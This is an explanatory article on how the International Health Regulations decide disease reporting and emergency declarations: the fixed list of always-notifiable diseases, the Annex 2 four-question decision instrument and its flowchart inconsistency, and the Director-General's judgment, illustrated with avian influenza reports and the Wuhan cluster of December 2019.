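# Fixed disease lists, decision algorithms and Director-General judgment under the International Health Regulations

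## What the International Health Regulations are and who decides under them

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the binding rules under which countries tell one another about disease outbreaks and other health dangers that may cross borders. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, adopted the present version in 2005, and it took effect in 2007. Under Article 2, the IHR aim to limit the international spread of disease without needless interference with travel and trade. Many disputes over the IHR come from the tension between these two aims. For example, a government that expects other countries to close their borders has a reason not to report an outbreak.

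Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), a country must report to WHO even a single case of any of four named diseases. For other events, its officials answer four yes-or-no questions to decide whether to report. WHO's Director-General judges whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern" (PHEIC).

People who write emergency rules for artificial intelligence (AI) can choose from much the same tools: a list of named dangers, a checklist, or an official with the power to judge. They too must plan for events that may have no precedent and that will first be reported by parties with reasons to delay. All three tools have operated side by side under the IHR since 2007, through real emergencies, so outsiders can check how well each one worked.

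### The closed list, 1951 to 2003

Governments began to negotiate common quarantine rules in Paris in 1851, when twelve nations, eleven of them European, met to discuss how to keep out cholera, plague and yellow fever with as little disruption to trade as possible. Over the next century they made a series of partial agreements. In 1951 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, replaced most of these with the International Sanitary Regulations, which covered six diseases: cholera, plague, relapsing fever, smallpox, typhus and yellow fever. The Assembly revised the rules in 1969 and renamed them the International Health Regulations. The official text of the 1969 version, *International Health Regulations* in the United Nations Treaty Series (1971), lists only four diseases, leaving out typhus and relapsing fever. PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024),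 a news release from the Pan American Health Organization, WHO's office for the Americas, says the 1969 version covered six.

The 1969 rules were simple to apply, since an official needed a reasonably certain diagnosis and a count of days. Once a national health administration learned of a first case that had arisen on its territory, it had 24 hours to notify WHO by telegram or telex, and another 24 to name the infected area. During an epidemic it reported cases and deaths at least once a week. An area with cholera, plague or smallpox could count as free of infection when at least twice the disease's incubation period had passed since the last patient died, recovered or went into isolation, provided that the disease had not spread to a neighbouring area. A rule that applies whenever a stated fact holds, without anyone weighing the circumstances, is a bright-line trigger.

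WHO's powers covered only the diseases on the list. Under Article 11, it could investigate an outbreak of one of these diseases only if the threat to other countries was serious and the government concerned agreed.

In 1981 the Assembly removed smallpox, which vaccination had wiped out, from the list, leaving cholera, plague and yellow fever. American doctors described the first cases of AIDS the same year. In 1995, with Ebola breaking out in Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) and plague and cholera back in regions that had been free of them, the Assembly called for a thorough revision of the regulations, which was still unfinished in 2003.

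Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) gave impetus to the revision of the IHR. A previously unknown coronavirus began to cause pneumonia in southern China in late 2002, and travellers carried it abroad in early 2003. Because SARS was not on the list, governments had no duty under the IHR to report cases, and Article 11 gave WHO no basis to propose an investigation. A longer list would not have helped, because nobody can list a disease before it appears. SARS also exposed a weakness that had little to do with the list. WHO depended on governments for its official information, and a government could delay providing it.

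### The 2005 text and the states it binds

The World Health Assembly adopted the new IHR on 23 May 2005, and they entered into force on 15 June 2007. In WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), "disease" means any illness or medical condition that could cause significant harm, whatever its origin, and an "event" can be an occurrence that merely creates a potential for disease. A chemical leak or a radiological accident may therefore qualify before anyone falls ill. WHO may also act on reports from sources other than governments, but it must first ask the state concerned to verify them, and the state has 24 hours to give an initial reply. If the state then turned down WHO's offer to help assess the danger, the 2005 text allowed WHO to share what it knew with other countries; the 2024 amendments changed the wording to "should". The drafters kept a short list for the clearest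 cases, which the UK Government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* gives as smallpox, polio, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS.

WHO regulations need no ratification and bind every member state that does not object by a deadline, which is why almost every country is a party. WHO's overview page, *International Health Regulations*, lists 196 States Parties (the IHR's term for the countries bound), made up of all 194 WHO members, the Holy See and Liechtenstein. Palestine became the 197th in December 2025, according to the international lawyer Gian Luca Burci's *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)* (2026).

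These countries are bound by different versions of the Regulations. The 2024 amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for 182 of the 196. Burci lists eleven states that rejected the amendments, including Brazil, Canada, Germany and the United States, and says that seven did so because their parliaments had not yet approved them.

The position of the United States is even less clear. Its government declared its exit from WHO complete on 22 January 2026, in CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* (2026), an analysis on a law and policy site, disputes this. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on condition that it paid its dues in full, and it owes at least $133 million. Leaving WHO would not settle whether the United States remains a party to the IHR, since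 Article 64 provides for parties that are not WHO members.

### Who does what

Each State Party must assess events on its own territory and report the serious ones to WHO. It does so through a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. The focal point gathers information from surveillance teams, ports and airports, clinics, hospitals and other ministries, and sends urgent communications to WHO, but the legal duty to report stays with the state. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) describes a newer body, the National IHR Authority, which coordinates how a government carries out the rules as a whole. Burci sees this as filling a gap in many countries, where the IHR had previously required only an office for communicating with WHO.

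The WHO secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, keeps its own contact points on call around the clock, at headquarters or in the regional offices. A message that reaches one of them should "activate" WHO's system for assessing and responding to events, according to training slides from PAHO (2023). The secretariat also scans for outbreaks itself.

The Director-General runs the secretariat and is the only person who can declare an emergency. The Director-General convenes an Emergency Committee for advice, choosing experts for each event, mostly from a standing roster. The committee should include at least one expert nominated by the affected state. It advises on whether the event is an emergency, when the emergency is over and what countries should do, but the Director-General makes the final determination under Article 49. For example, the committee for the Ebola epidemic in the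 Democratic Republic of the Congo met in November 2026, and WHO (2026) published updated recommendations afterwards. A separate Review Committee advises on how well the IHR work and has no part in declaring emergencies.

The World Health Assembly adopts and amends the Regulations. It also receives a yearly report on how they are working, such as WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). The Assembly does not vote on whether an outbreak is an emergency.

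### Reporting an event and declaring an emergency

A state decides whether to notify WHO of an event, and the Director-General decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). They make these decisions at different times and by different tests, but news reports often treat them as one.

Both decisions depend on the definition of a PHEIC, which has three parts. The event must be extraordinary, it must pose a health risk to other countries because disease could spread across borders, and it must "potentially" call for countries to coordinate their response. The definition sets no minimum number of cases, deaths or countries. Because "risk" means a likelihood, an event can qualify before the disease has crossed a border, and "potentially" means it can qualify before a joint response is needed. UNCTAD's *PHEIC*, a United Nations glossary entry, describes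 a situation that is "serious, unusual or unexpected" and may call for immediate action, but neither "serious" nor "immediate" is in the legal definition. Since September 2025 the Director-General can also rank a PHEIC as a "pandemic emergency", a higher level with further conditions.

| | Notification | Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The state where the event occurs | The Director-General |
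| Test | The event *may* constitute a PHEIC, judged by the IHR's Annex 2 | The event *does* constitute a PHEIC |
| Time limit | 24 hours after the state has assessed the event | None for the decision as a whole |
| Who is told | WHO, at first largely in confidence | All States Parties, then the public |

The test for notification is whether an event may be a PHEIC, so a state that notifies WHO is not conceding that it has an emergency. Most notified events never become PHEICs, and Directors-General declared seven between 2009 and 2022. Article 12 allows the Director-General to declare a PHEIC based on any information WHO has received, even if the affected state has not notified WHO. WHO must consult that state, but if the two disagree, the Director-General decides.

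A state can delay the moment when WHO learns anything reliable, and the move away from a clear-cut rule made this easier. Under the 1969 rules, the 24-hour notification period began when the health administration learned of a first case. Under the present Article 6, it does not begin until the state has assessed the information. Under Annex 1, every country should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, but this is a standard for the country's health system and is harder for outsiders to check than the date on a telegram.

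### Missed alarms and false alarms

Any trigger can fail by missing a real emergency (a missed alarm) or by flagging an event that would have come to little (a false alarm). Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that a trigger flags, and specificity is the share of harmless events that it leaves unflagged.

Suppose, with invented figures, that governments look into 1,000 unusual health events in a year and 10 of them are real emergencies. A cautious rule flags 9 of the 10 emergencies and 99 of the 990 harmless events. Its sensitivity is 90 percent (9 of 10 emergencies flagged), and its specificity is also 90 percent (891 of 990 harmless events not flagged). But 99 of its 108 alarms, or eleven in twelve, are false, because real emergencies are so rare that even a small error rate among the harmless events produces more false alarms than true ones. A stricter rule flags 6 of the 10 emergencies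 and only 10 of the harmless events. Its specificity is about 99 percent and it raises just 16 alarms, but it misses four emergencies.

Which rule is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If an alarm means a confidential message to WHO and some hours of staff time, it is worth accepting 99 false alarms to catch three more emergencies. If it means cancelled flights and lost exports for the country concerned, 99 false alarms would do great damage, and governments would soon ignore them. On this reasoning, notification should lean towards the cautious rule and declaration towards the strict one. The wording is consistent with this, since notification covers events that "may constitute" an emergency and declaration requires one that "does constitute" an emergency.

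A closed list has very high sensitivity for the diseases on it and none for any others, so the three-disease list of 1981 would have missed SARS however carefully officials applied it.

The IHR define a PHEIC as an event "which is determined" to meet the conditions, so in law an emergency exists only once the Director-General has declared it. Counting the emergencies that the system missed therefore requires a separate standard for what a real one is.

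Because governments decide what to notify before the Director-General decides what is an emergency, the notification rule also affects which events reach the Director-General. If the cautious rule governs notification, the Director-General has 108 events to consider instead of 1,000, which is much easier. But the tenth emergency is not among the 108 because its government never flagged it, so the Director-General cannot identify it from the notifications, however good their judgment. The Director-General can still learn of it through WHO's own surveillance and the unofficial reports that the 2005 text allows WHO to use.

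## The four diseases that must be reported from a single case

Annex 2 of the IHR, which governs notification, requires governments to report even a single case of four diseases: smallpox, poliomyelitis due to wild-type polioviruses, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and SARS. Wild-type polioviruses are those that circulate naturally, as opposed to strains that descend from the live virus in the oral vaccine. According to WHO's briefing for governments, *Notification and other reporting requirements under the IHR (2005)*, states must notify a single case "irrespective of the context in which it occurs", so a health ministry cannot decide to withhold one because the patient has recovered or nobody else fell ill.

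For other events, a state must notify WHO if the answer to at least two of the four questions is yes. Annex 2 describes a case of any of the four diseases as "unusual or unexpected" and as one that "may have serious public health impact". Those phrases match two of the questions, so the drafters in effect answered yes to both in 2005 for every future case.

Each disease is on the list for good reason. Smallpox no longer occurs in nature, so a single patient would mean that the virus had escaped from a laboratory or that someone had released it. SARS has not appeared since 2004. Only about one poliovirus infection in 200 causes paralysis, so one paralysed child points to many silent infections. With influenza, the worry is a new virus to which people have little or no immunity. WHO explained in its weekly bulletin in January 2004 that such a virus could emerge when animal and human flu viruses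 circulate side by side and exchange genes. Early detection also lets scientists sequence the new virus and check whether antiviral drugs work against it, according to *Novel Influenza A Virus Infections* (2007) from CDC, the US public health agency.

### What counts as a case

Annex 2 does not define the four diseases, but a footnote refers to the case definitions that WHO published in February 2009. A post on the online forum FluTrackers, *Case definitions for the 4 diseases requiring notification to WHO*, reproduces them.

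| Disease | What a notifiable case requires | What falls outside the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Fever followed by the typical rash, no other diagnosis, and laboratory confirmation | Illness without the typical rash |
| Polio | Paralysis that suggests polio, and wild virus in stool from the patient or a close contact | Wild virus in sewage or in people without paralysis; vaccine-derived virus |
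| Influenza of a new subtype | Laboratory confirmation of a recent infection, with or without illness | In many cases, a positive result from a single antibody test |
| SARS | Laboratory confirmation, plus either severe lung disease that nothing else explains or work in a laboratory that handles the virus | Pneumonia of unknown cause |

WHO set a higher standard of evidence for smallpox and SARS than for influenza, because nearly every positive test is wrong when a disease is absent from the world. It calls the predictive value of a positive SARS test "extremely low" while the virus is not known to be spreading among people, and it wants at least one of its reference laboratories to verify the result. For smallpox, it advises laboratories to test only patients with the full clinical picture. WHO accepts that this could miss an unusual case, because it considers a false positive far more likely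 than the return of the disease.

An influenza virus counts as "new" unless its haemagglutinin, the surface protein that the H in names such as H5N1 refers to, is one of the H1 or H3 variants that already circulate widely in people. Countries must therefore notify human infections with pig viruses called H1N1 or H3N2, even though seasonal flu viruses have the same names.

Poliovirus found in sewage, or in someone without paralysis, does not meet the polio definition, but WHO considers that states must generally notify it anyway because it meets at least two of the four criteria. The UK Government's protocol goes further, listing all "polioviruses" as always notifiable, while the treaty lists only "wild-type" poliovirus.

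### When the 24 hours begin

The 24-hour deadline runs from the state's own assessment. With an always-notifiable disease, the state has little to assess beyond whether the patient meets the definition, so laboratory confirmation is the natural starting point. British officials follow this approach, notifying WHO of a listed disease within 24 hours of confirmation and of any other event within 24 hours of assessment. The health department must sign off first in both cases. Officials may talk to WHO earlier about a strongly suspected case.

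The 24 hours do not include the time before confirmation. WHO's *Influenza at the human-animal interface* (2026), a summary of cases from January to March 2026, shows how long that can be. A child in Bangladesh fell ill with H5 influenza on 21 January and died on 1 February. The national laboratory received the sample and confirmed the virus on 7 February, and Bangladesh notified WHO two days later.

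Some governments also took weeks or months to notify WHO after confirmation. Italy, by contrast, reported a traveller with H9N2 influenza within a day or so of identifying the subtype. China's national influenza centre confirmed a case of H10N3 on 14 January, and China notified WHO on 9 February. In Brazil, a laboratory found signs of a pig-origin H3N2 virus in a boy's sample on 12 September 2025, and the virus's genetic sequence was in an international database by 1 October. Brazil notified WHO almost four months later, on 26 January 2026. A government can always reply that it had not finished its assessment, but a confirmed case of a listed disease at least leaves a dated laboratory result that outsiders can compare with the date of notification.

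### The diseases that officials must assess

Annex 2 also contains a longer list of diseases that states do not have to notify automatically. It names cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever and the viral haemorrhagic fevers Ebola, Lassa and Marburg. States must always assess an event involving any of these against the four questions, and they notify WHO only if at least two answers are yes.

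The drafters gave a different reason for this assessment list, writing that its diseases "have demonstrated the ability" to do serious harm and spread quickly between countries. This describes the diseases in general and leaves open whether a particular outbreak is serious. A few cholera cases may not be unusual in a country that has cholera every year, but under Annex 2's guidance the same cases would count as unexpected in a country that had eliminated the disease.

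Cholera, plague and yellow fever, the three diseases left on the old list in 1981, stopped being automatically notifiable when the new Regulations took effect in June 2007. The last entry on the assessment list covers "other diseases that are of special national or regional concern", such as dengue, Rift Valley fever and meningococcal disease, so a government can add diseases for its own use without seeking approval.

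Any other event of potential international concern, including one with an unknown cause, goes through the same four questions. The assessment list therefore adds little to the legal duty, but it stops officials from dismissing an Ebola outbreak as routine without working through the questions.

### How the list ages

The four always-notifiable diseases reflect what worried governments in 2005, two years after SARS. The world had been free of smallpox since the late 1970s, and nobody has reported SARS for two decades. Ebola has stayed on the assessment list, while COVID-19, mpox and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease first identified in 2012, all caused later alarms but are on neither list. A close relative of the SARS virus causes COVID-19, but WHO's definition of SARS requires infection with the SARS coronavirus itself. Of the seven PHEICs that Directors-General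 declared between 2009 and 2022, only two, influenza in 2009 and polio in 2014, were for diseases on the always-notifiable list.

Keeping smallpox and SARS on the list creates almost no burden, since a rule about an absent disease hardly ever applies. The problem with an ageing list is the diseases it omits. Adding them is slow because the list is part of the Regulations, which the World Health Assembly has to amend, and states may then reject the change.

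WHO's *Article-by-Article compilation of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2023), from the last round of amendments, contains two proposals that would have changed the list. Japan wanted to add clusters of severe pneumonia of unknown cause and clusters of other severe infections "in which human to human transmission cannot be ruled out". Brazil wanted to replace Annex 2 with 17 questions, scored at one point for each yes, with notification required from about five points. Under Brazil's scheme, a single case would no longer have been enough in itself, and one mild infection with a new flu virus could well have scored too low to require notification.

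The Assembly adopted neither proposal. In June 2024 it left the four diseases unchanged and added a version of Japan's idea elsewhere in Annex 2. WHO's certified text now lists "clusters of cases of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause" as an example of events that officials must assess using the four questions. The 2005 wording already covered events of unknown cause, so this changed less than it may seem. The amendment took effect in September 2025, more than two and a half years after WHO compiled the proposals.

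Japan's version would have required officials to notify every such cluster, so a government could not have delayed by saying it was still deciding whether one was serious. But the rule would still have depended on judgment, because "cluster", "severe" and "unknown" are open to interpretation in a way that a count of smallpox cases is not. Hospitals also see pneumonia without an identified cause all the time, and in the first days of almost any new infection nobody can rule out spread between people. Japan's rule would have caught more real emergencies, but it would also have produced many more false alarms.

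WHO can change which cases the list covers without the Assembly, by rewriting a case definition. In 2006 it told countries to notify probable cases of H5N1 influenza as well as confirmed ones, such as a person who died of an unexplained respiratory illness and had a link to a confirmed case, according to CIDRAP's *WHO issues definitions for human H5N1 cases*. The 2009 definition dropped probable cases but added people with no symptoms and every influenza A virus with pandemic potential. WHO's *Influenza (avian and other zoonotic) Outbreak Toolbox* (2024) still refers countries to the 2009 text. A new definition can broaden or narrow what counts as a listed disease, but it cannot add a disease such as MERS to the list.

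### Avian influenza, one case at a time

Of the four diseases, countries report influenza most often. Between 16 October and 4 November 2026, the United States notified WHO of three people with H5 influenza in Washington State, according to WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026). All three worked on dairy farms in Yakima County where the virus had infected cattle. One of them died, the first known death after exposure to infected dairy cattle or their surroundings. The US focal point sent the notifications about nine months after the US government declared its exit from WHO complete. WHO found no evidence of spread between people and rated the risk to the general population as low.

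Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026), a blog post that reprints an update from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, gives a US total of 76 human H5 cases between April 2024 and late November 2026. Of these, 46 people had been exposed to dairy cattle, 24 to poultry operations and three to other animals, while three had no known exposure to animals. Worldwide, countries reported 1,005 human H5N1 cases between 2003 and early October 2026, according to *H5N1 avian influenza case reported in China, in man entering from Vietnam* (Herriman, 2026). No Director-General has declared a PHEIC over any of these cases.

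The benefit of the single-case rule is clearest in cases where a government could most easily have argued against reporting. Herriman describes a man with a cough and a runny nose whom Chinese health officers screened at a border crossing with Viet Nam on 2 November 2026. His sample tested positive for H5N1 in China, but later samples tested negative in Viet Nam. His cough was gone two days after the screening, and he had no known contact with infected animals. Officials working through the four questions could have found reasons to wait, but China reported him. Cambodia also notified WHO of a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms, whom health teams found in early 2026 while testing people around sick poultry.

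Frequent use also makes reporting routine. WHO's summary for 23 January to 31 March 2026 lists thirteen people with animal flu viruses, and its *Influenza at the human-animal interface summary and assessment, 8 May 2026* (2026) adds ten for the following weeks, or roughly three cases a fortnight. These reports give WHO a baseline against which a change in the virus, or a group of patients with no link to animals, would stand out.

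The rule does not settle whether there is an emergency, since it applies equally to a man with a runny nose and to the first patient of a pandemic. It also applies to viruses that rarely do much harm. Avian Flu Diary's *One Health* (2026) quotes WHO's Western Pacific office as reporting 190 cases of H9N2, another bird flu virus, in the region since 2015, most of them mild, with two deaths. Judging the danger takes other evidence, such as tests on contacts, genetic changes in the virus and the course of outbreaks in animals. In FAO/WHO/WOAH (2026), a joint assessment published in May, WHO, the UN's food agency and the World Organisation for Animal Health weighed that evidence and rated the global public health risk from H5 viruses as low.

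The rule also does not help to find cases. Avian Flu Diary notes that China is more likely to detect H9N2 in children, whom hospitals often prioritise for testing, while many infected adults never see a doctor. A prompt report can also lack detail. When Oregon announced its second H5N1 case on 25 November 2026, the European agency noted that there was no public information on how the person had caught the virus. Article 6 obliges a state to keep sending WHO the details it has, but those messages are largely confidential and may lack details that investigators have not yet found.

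## Annex 2: the four questions that decide whether a state must report

When an outbreak involves none of the four always-notifiable diseases, a state must report it only if the answer to at least two of the four questions in Annex 2 is yes. The Regulations call these questions the "decision instrument". Officials must use their own judgment to answer them, often within days and with little information.

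### The questions and their sub-questions

Beneath the four questions are eleven sub-questions. The table shortens the wording in WHO's certified text.

| Question | Sub-questions |
|---|---|
| Is the public health impact of the event serious? | Is the number of cases or deaths large for the place, time or population? Could the event have a high public health impact? Does the country need outside help to detect, investigate or control it? |
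| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Is it unusual? Is it unexpected from a public health perspective? |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Is there evidence of a link to similar events in other states? Does anything suggest that the agent, its vehicle (such as food) or its host could cross a border? |
| Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions? | Have similar events led to restrictions before? Is the suspected source a food, water or other product that has crossed a border? Did the event occur at an international gathering or in an area of intense tourism? Have foreign officials or international media asked for more information? |

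A yes to any sub-question makes the answer to its main question yes, so two yeses under different main questions are enough to require notification. This threshold is low, since 44 of the 55 possible pairs of sub-questions meet it.

Annex 2 also gives non-binding examples. Infections among health staff, signs that a treatment is failing, or an outbreak in a crowded area point towards a high public health impact. An event is unusual if, for instance, nobody knows the cause or patients are sicker than expected. It is unexpected if the country had eliminated the disease or had never reported it.

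The fourth question is about how other governments will react, which may have little to do with how dangerous the disease is. A query from a foreign journalist can be enough for a yes. WHO's *Global Crises* (2000), a paper on its plans for the new Regulations, reports that India lost $1.7 billion after a plague outbreak in 1994 because other countries reacted far more strongly than the danger justified. WHO argued that such situations needed a measured response from a credible third party. It can give one only if it hears about the event early.

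### The six pairs on the flowchart

The four questions form six possible pairs. Annex 2 contains a flowchart, which WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* (2008) prints on a single page. The flowchart starts with seriousness and ends as soon as it reaches a result, so officials do not always have to answer all four questions.

If the impact is serious, officials consider in order whether the event is unusual or unexpected, the risk of spread, and the risk of restrictions, and they notify WHO as soon as one answer is yes. If the impact is not serious, they still consider whether the event is unusual or unexpected. If it is, they go on to the risk of spread and then the risk of restrictions. Otherwise they go straight to a box marked "Not notified at this stage".

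| The two yeses | Route through the flowchart | Flowchart | Written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, unusual | Serious: yes. Unusual: yes. | Notify | Notify |
| Serious, spread | Serious: yes. Unusual: no. Spread: yes. | Notify | Notify |
| Serious, restrictions | Serious: yes. Unusual: no. Spread: no. Restrictions: yes. | Notify | Notify |
| Unusual, spread | Serious: no. Unusual: yes. Spread: yes. | Notify | Notify |
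| Unusual, restrictions | Serious: no. Unusual: yes. Spread: no. Restrictions: yes. | Notify | Notify |
| Spread, restrictions | Serious: no. Unusual: no. | Do not notify yet | Notify |

The flowchart and the written rule in Annex 2 agree on five of the six possible pairs of criteria. They disagree when an event meets only the third and fourth. The sentence at the end of the annex requires a state to notify WHO if an event meets "any two of the four criteria", but an official who follows the flowchart and answers no to the first two questions never reaches the other two.

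WHO's *Work sheet on the International Health Regulations revision proposals* (2003), an exercise for officials trying out a prototype of the questions, includes a case where the flowchart and the written rule can give different results. Seven people get food poisoning from a kebab stand beside a major hotel in the capital. The stand is notorious for poor hygiene, and nobody has died. A group of visiting businessmen stopped there the evening before they flew home. The outbreak is neither serious nor unusual, so the flowchart ends there. But people who may be ill have crossed a border, and the area around a major hotel could count as one of intense tourism. On a literal reading of the written rule, the government would have to notify WHO of the outbreak.

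The written rule has the stronger claim to be the law, because it uses the words "shall notify" and WHO's briefing for governments also describes the duty as covering events that meet any two criteria. However, the flowchart is part of the same annex, and a government that followed it could reasonably say it had used the instrument as printed. The conflict probably matters little for dangerous outbreaks, because a disease that threatens to cross borders and provoke trade bans will usually also be serious or unusual. It is more likely to arise with exported food that carries a common germ and has made only a few people ill.

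### Words left to judgment

Annex 2 gives no figures for "serious", "significant", "unusual" or "large". *Global Public Health Security*, an article on the new Regulations, acknowledges that each question takes some judgment to answer. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a study of how well the questions work, calls the criteria broad and nonspecific but argues that they need some flexibility to cover unknown threats.

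Another example from WHO's 2003 exercise shows how much can depend on these words. A country averages about 120 cholera cases and five deaths a year. This year it has had 75 cases and three deaths in the first three months, all in a remote rural area. That is well above the 30 cases of an average quarter, but cholera in this country is seasonal, so 75 may be normal for these months. About 4 percent of patients have died, the same share as usual.

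Whether the outbreak is unusual depends on the same missing seasonal figures. The risk of spread from a remote area seems small. The country exports little, and mostly to neighbours that also have cholera, so restrictions seem unlikely. But cholera outbreaks have led to restrictions before, and under one sub-question that is enough for a yes. Careful officials could therefore reach different results, and some might decline to answer without monthly figures. WHO gave no model answers. It had participants write down their answers before any discussion, then compare the result with their opinion and note what information they lacked. WHO later published guidance for focal points, and added case scenarios after experts and users reviewed it in Geneva in October 2008.

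The 2024 amendments did not define any of these words, so officials still decide the answers. But the new wording on clusters of severe respiratory disease makes some yes answers hard to avoid. Annex 2 lists an unknown agent as an example of an unusual event, so a cluster of unknown cause gets a yes on that question. If the patients are also severely ill, it is close to a second yes. A government that wanted to avoid notifying WHO would do better to argue that the patients do not form a cluster, or that laboratories have not finished looking for a known cause.

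### How the drafters arrived at four questions

WHO's initial idea was to have countries report syndromes, meaning groups of symptoms that doctors can recognise before they know the cause. David Fidler's *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security* (2005) describes a January 1998 draft that included "acute respiratory syndrome", five years before SARS. Governments would have judged a syndrome's urgency by five criteria: rapid transmission, unexpectedly many deaths, a newly recognised syndrome, a high political or media profile, and trade and travel restrictions.

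WHO tested syndrome reporting in several countries and gave it up because syndromes were difficult to report in the field and could not be linked to preset rules for controlling spread. In its 2000 paper, WHO proposed that states should report all urgent international health risks, and argued that any list of diseases "could become obsolete the day after it was printed". An early version of the algorithm had nine parameters, including the danger from the disease itself, the country's capacity to contain the event, the event's international media profile and whether it occurred in a densely populated area.

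The Swedish Institute for Infectious Diseases then worked out the criteria for a simpler instrument. The prototype, WHO's *Proposed Draft Decision Instrument for Assessment of Public Health Emergencies*, already has the four main questions and a flowchart with the same boxes as the final one. One of its twelve sub-questions is whether the cause is unknown, which the final version reduces to an example. Another is whether the event has attracted "a high degree of international media attention". The final version replaces this with whether foreign officials or international media have asked for more information, which is easier to establish.

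By January 2004 WHO had a full draft that required a state to notify it of an event if the answer to two of the four questions was yes (Fidler, *Revision of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations*, 2004). The draft had moved away from named diseases, but many governments wanted some of them back. According to WHO's *Summary report of regional consultations* (2004), governments generally accepted the four questions but disagreed on whether a list should be binding or only indicative. One suggestion was for a special committee to choose the diseases and update the list periodically. This would have avoided the slow process of amending the Regulations, but the final text has no such committee.

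WHO's *Review and approval of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2005), the draft that the chair of the negotiations circulated in January 2005, contained two lists. Under the first, countries would have to report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or, in areas that had eradicated it, polio. Influenza was not yet on this list. The second named nine diseases that officials would always have to assess, including inhalational anthrax, Nipah virus infection and Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever. The final version dropped those three and added West Nile fever.

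Negotiators also changed how the Regulations treat deliberate attacks. The January draft gave the known or suspected release of a chemical, biological or radionuclear agent, whether intentional or accidental, as an example of an unexpected event. The final Annex 2 dropped this example and refers only to hazardous materials that spread "naturally or otherwise". According to Fidler, governments also disagreed over a separate article that would have required states to share information and samples after a deliberate release. The United States wanted it, while Brazil and Iran wanted it removed. Article 7 of the final text does not mention attacks but covers them, because it requires a state to give WHO all relevant public health information about an unexpected or unusual event that may be an international emergency, "irrespective of origin or source".

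The most important change may have been to the deadline. The January draft gave a state 24 or 48 hours (the negotiators had not yet chosen) from when it *received* public health information. The final text starts the 24 hours only after the state's own assessment, so the negotiators gave up a starting point that outsiders could sometimes have checked. During the latest round of amendments, Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand proposed a 48-hour limit on the assessment (WHO 2023), but governments did not adopt it.

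### When the questions give no answer

A decision not to report an event is provisional. According to the last box on the flowchart, officials should reassess the event when more information becomes available. The Regulations also give WHO three other ways to learn about it.

Article 8 lets a state consult WHO about events that do not require notification, especially when officials know too little to answer the four questions. The state can ask WHO to help assess the evidence, and WHO largely keeps the exchange confidential, as it would a notification. The 2005 text said that a state "may" consult WHO in these cases. The 2024 amendments changed this to "should" and added "in a timely manner", which encourages consultation more strongly but still does not require it.

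The second is for WHO to use unofficial reports under Article 9, for example from news media, doctors or laboratories, once it has tried to verify them with the state concerned. WHO may keep the source's identity confidential only where this is duly justified. Other countries must also, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours of receiving evidence that an infected traveller or contaminated goods have arrived from abroad. WHO may therefore learn of an outbreak from another country even if the government concerned has not reported it.

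The old Regulations gave WHO no such power. Fidler found only one instance of WHO publishing information about an outbreak of a listed disease that the affected country had not reported, cholera in Guinea in 1970. The Director-General admitted at the time that the Regulations did not support this. By the late 1990s WHO was nevertheless collecting unofficial reports routinely, and Article 9 later gave this practice a legal basis. Between January 1998 and March 2002 WHO used its outbreak network to identify and investigate 538 outbreaks in 132 countries.

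Article 10 gives a state 24 hours to send WHO an initial reply and whatever public health information is available. The January 2005 draft would have required this information only "as soon as possible". The state must then supply the information it would include in a notification. The Article 10 deadline, unlike the one in Article 6, starts with a message from WHO, so WHO can tell exactly when a reply is late. But an acknowledgement counts as an initial reply, and the Regulations set no penalty for a late reply.

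These articles matter because the questions have no effect unless someone applies them. According to WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)*, researchers who studied the annex for WHO concluded that the barriers to notification probably lay within countries rather than in Annex 2 itself. They pointed to weak surveillance, poor flow of information and governments' fear of travel and trade restrictions.

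### Wuhan, 31 December 2019

On 31 December 2019 the health commission of Wuhan, a Chinese city of about 11 million people, published a notice about 27 cases of viral pneumonia. Seven of the patients were severely ill, and several had links to the Huanan seafood market. Investigators had not identified the cause. The commission said it had found no clear evidence of spread between people and no infections among medical staff.

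An official in Beijing who put those facts through the four questions that day could have answered as follows.

- **Serious impact: arguable.** Twenty-seven pneumonia patients are not many for a large city in winter, and the notice gave no sign that China needed outside help. But a quarter of them were severely ill, in a densely populated city, and Annex 2 gives high population density as an example of what adds to an event's impact.
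- **Unusual or unexpected: yes.** The agent was unknown.
- **International spread: unclear.** There were no known cases abroad, and the notice gave no clear evidence of spread between people. An official could point to Wuhan's international airport, but most of Annex 2's examples of a link through travel presuppose that the disease is already spreading locally.
- **Travel or trade restrictions: yes.** SARS, another severe pneumonia that had first appeared in China without a known cause, had led to travel restrictions in 2003. Health authorities in other countries were also contacting WHO about the cluster that day.

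Firm yes answers on unusualness and restrictions were enough to require notification, whether or not the impact was serious. If it was serious, the official would have reached notification at the second question. If it was not, a yes on unusualness and a no on spread would have led to the question about restrictions, where a yes also meant notification. The fourth answer was the weak point. An official who wanted to avoid notifying could have denied that the cluster resembled SARS, and there would have been few foreign enquiries to count before the notice became public.

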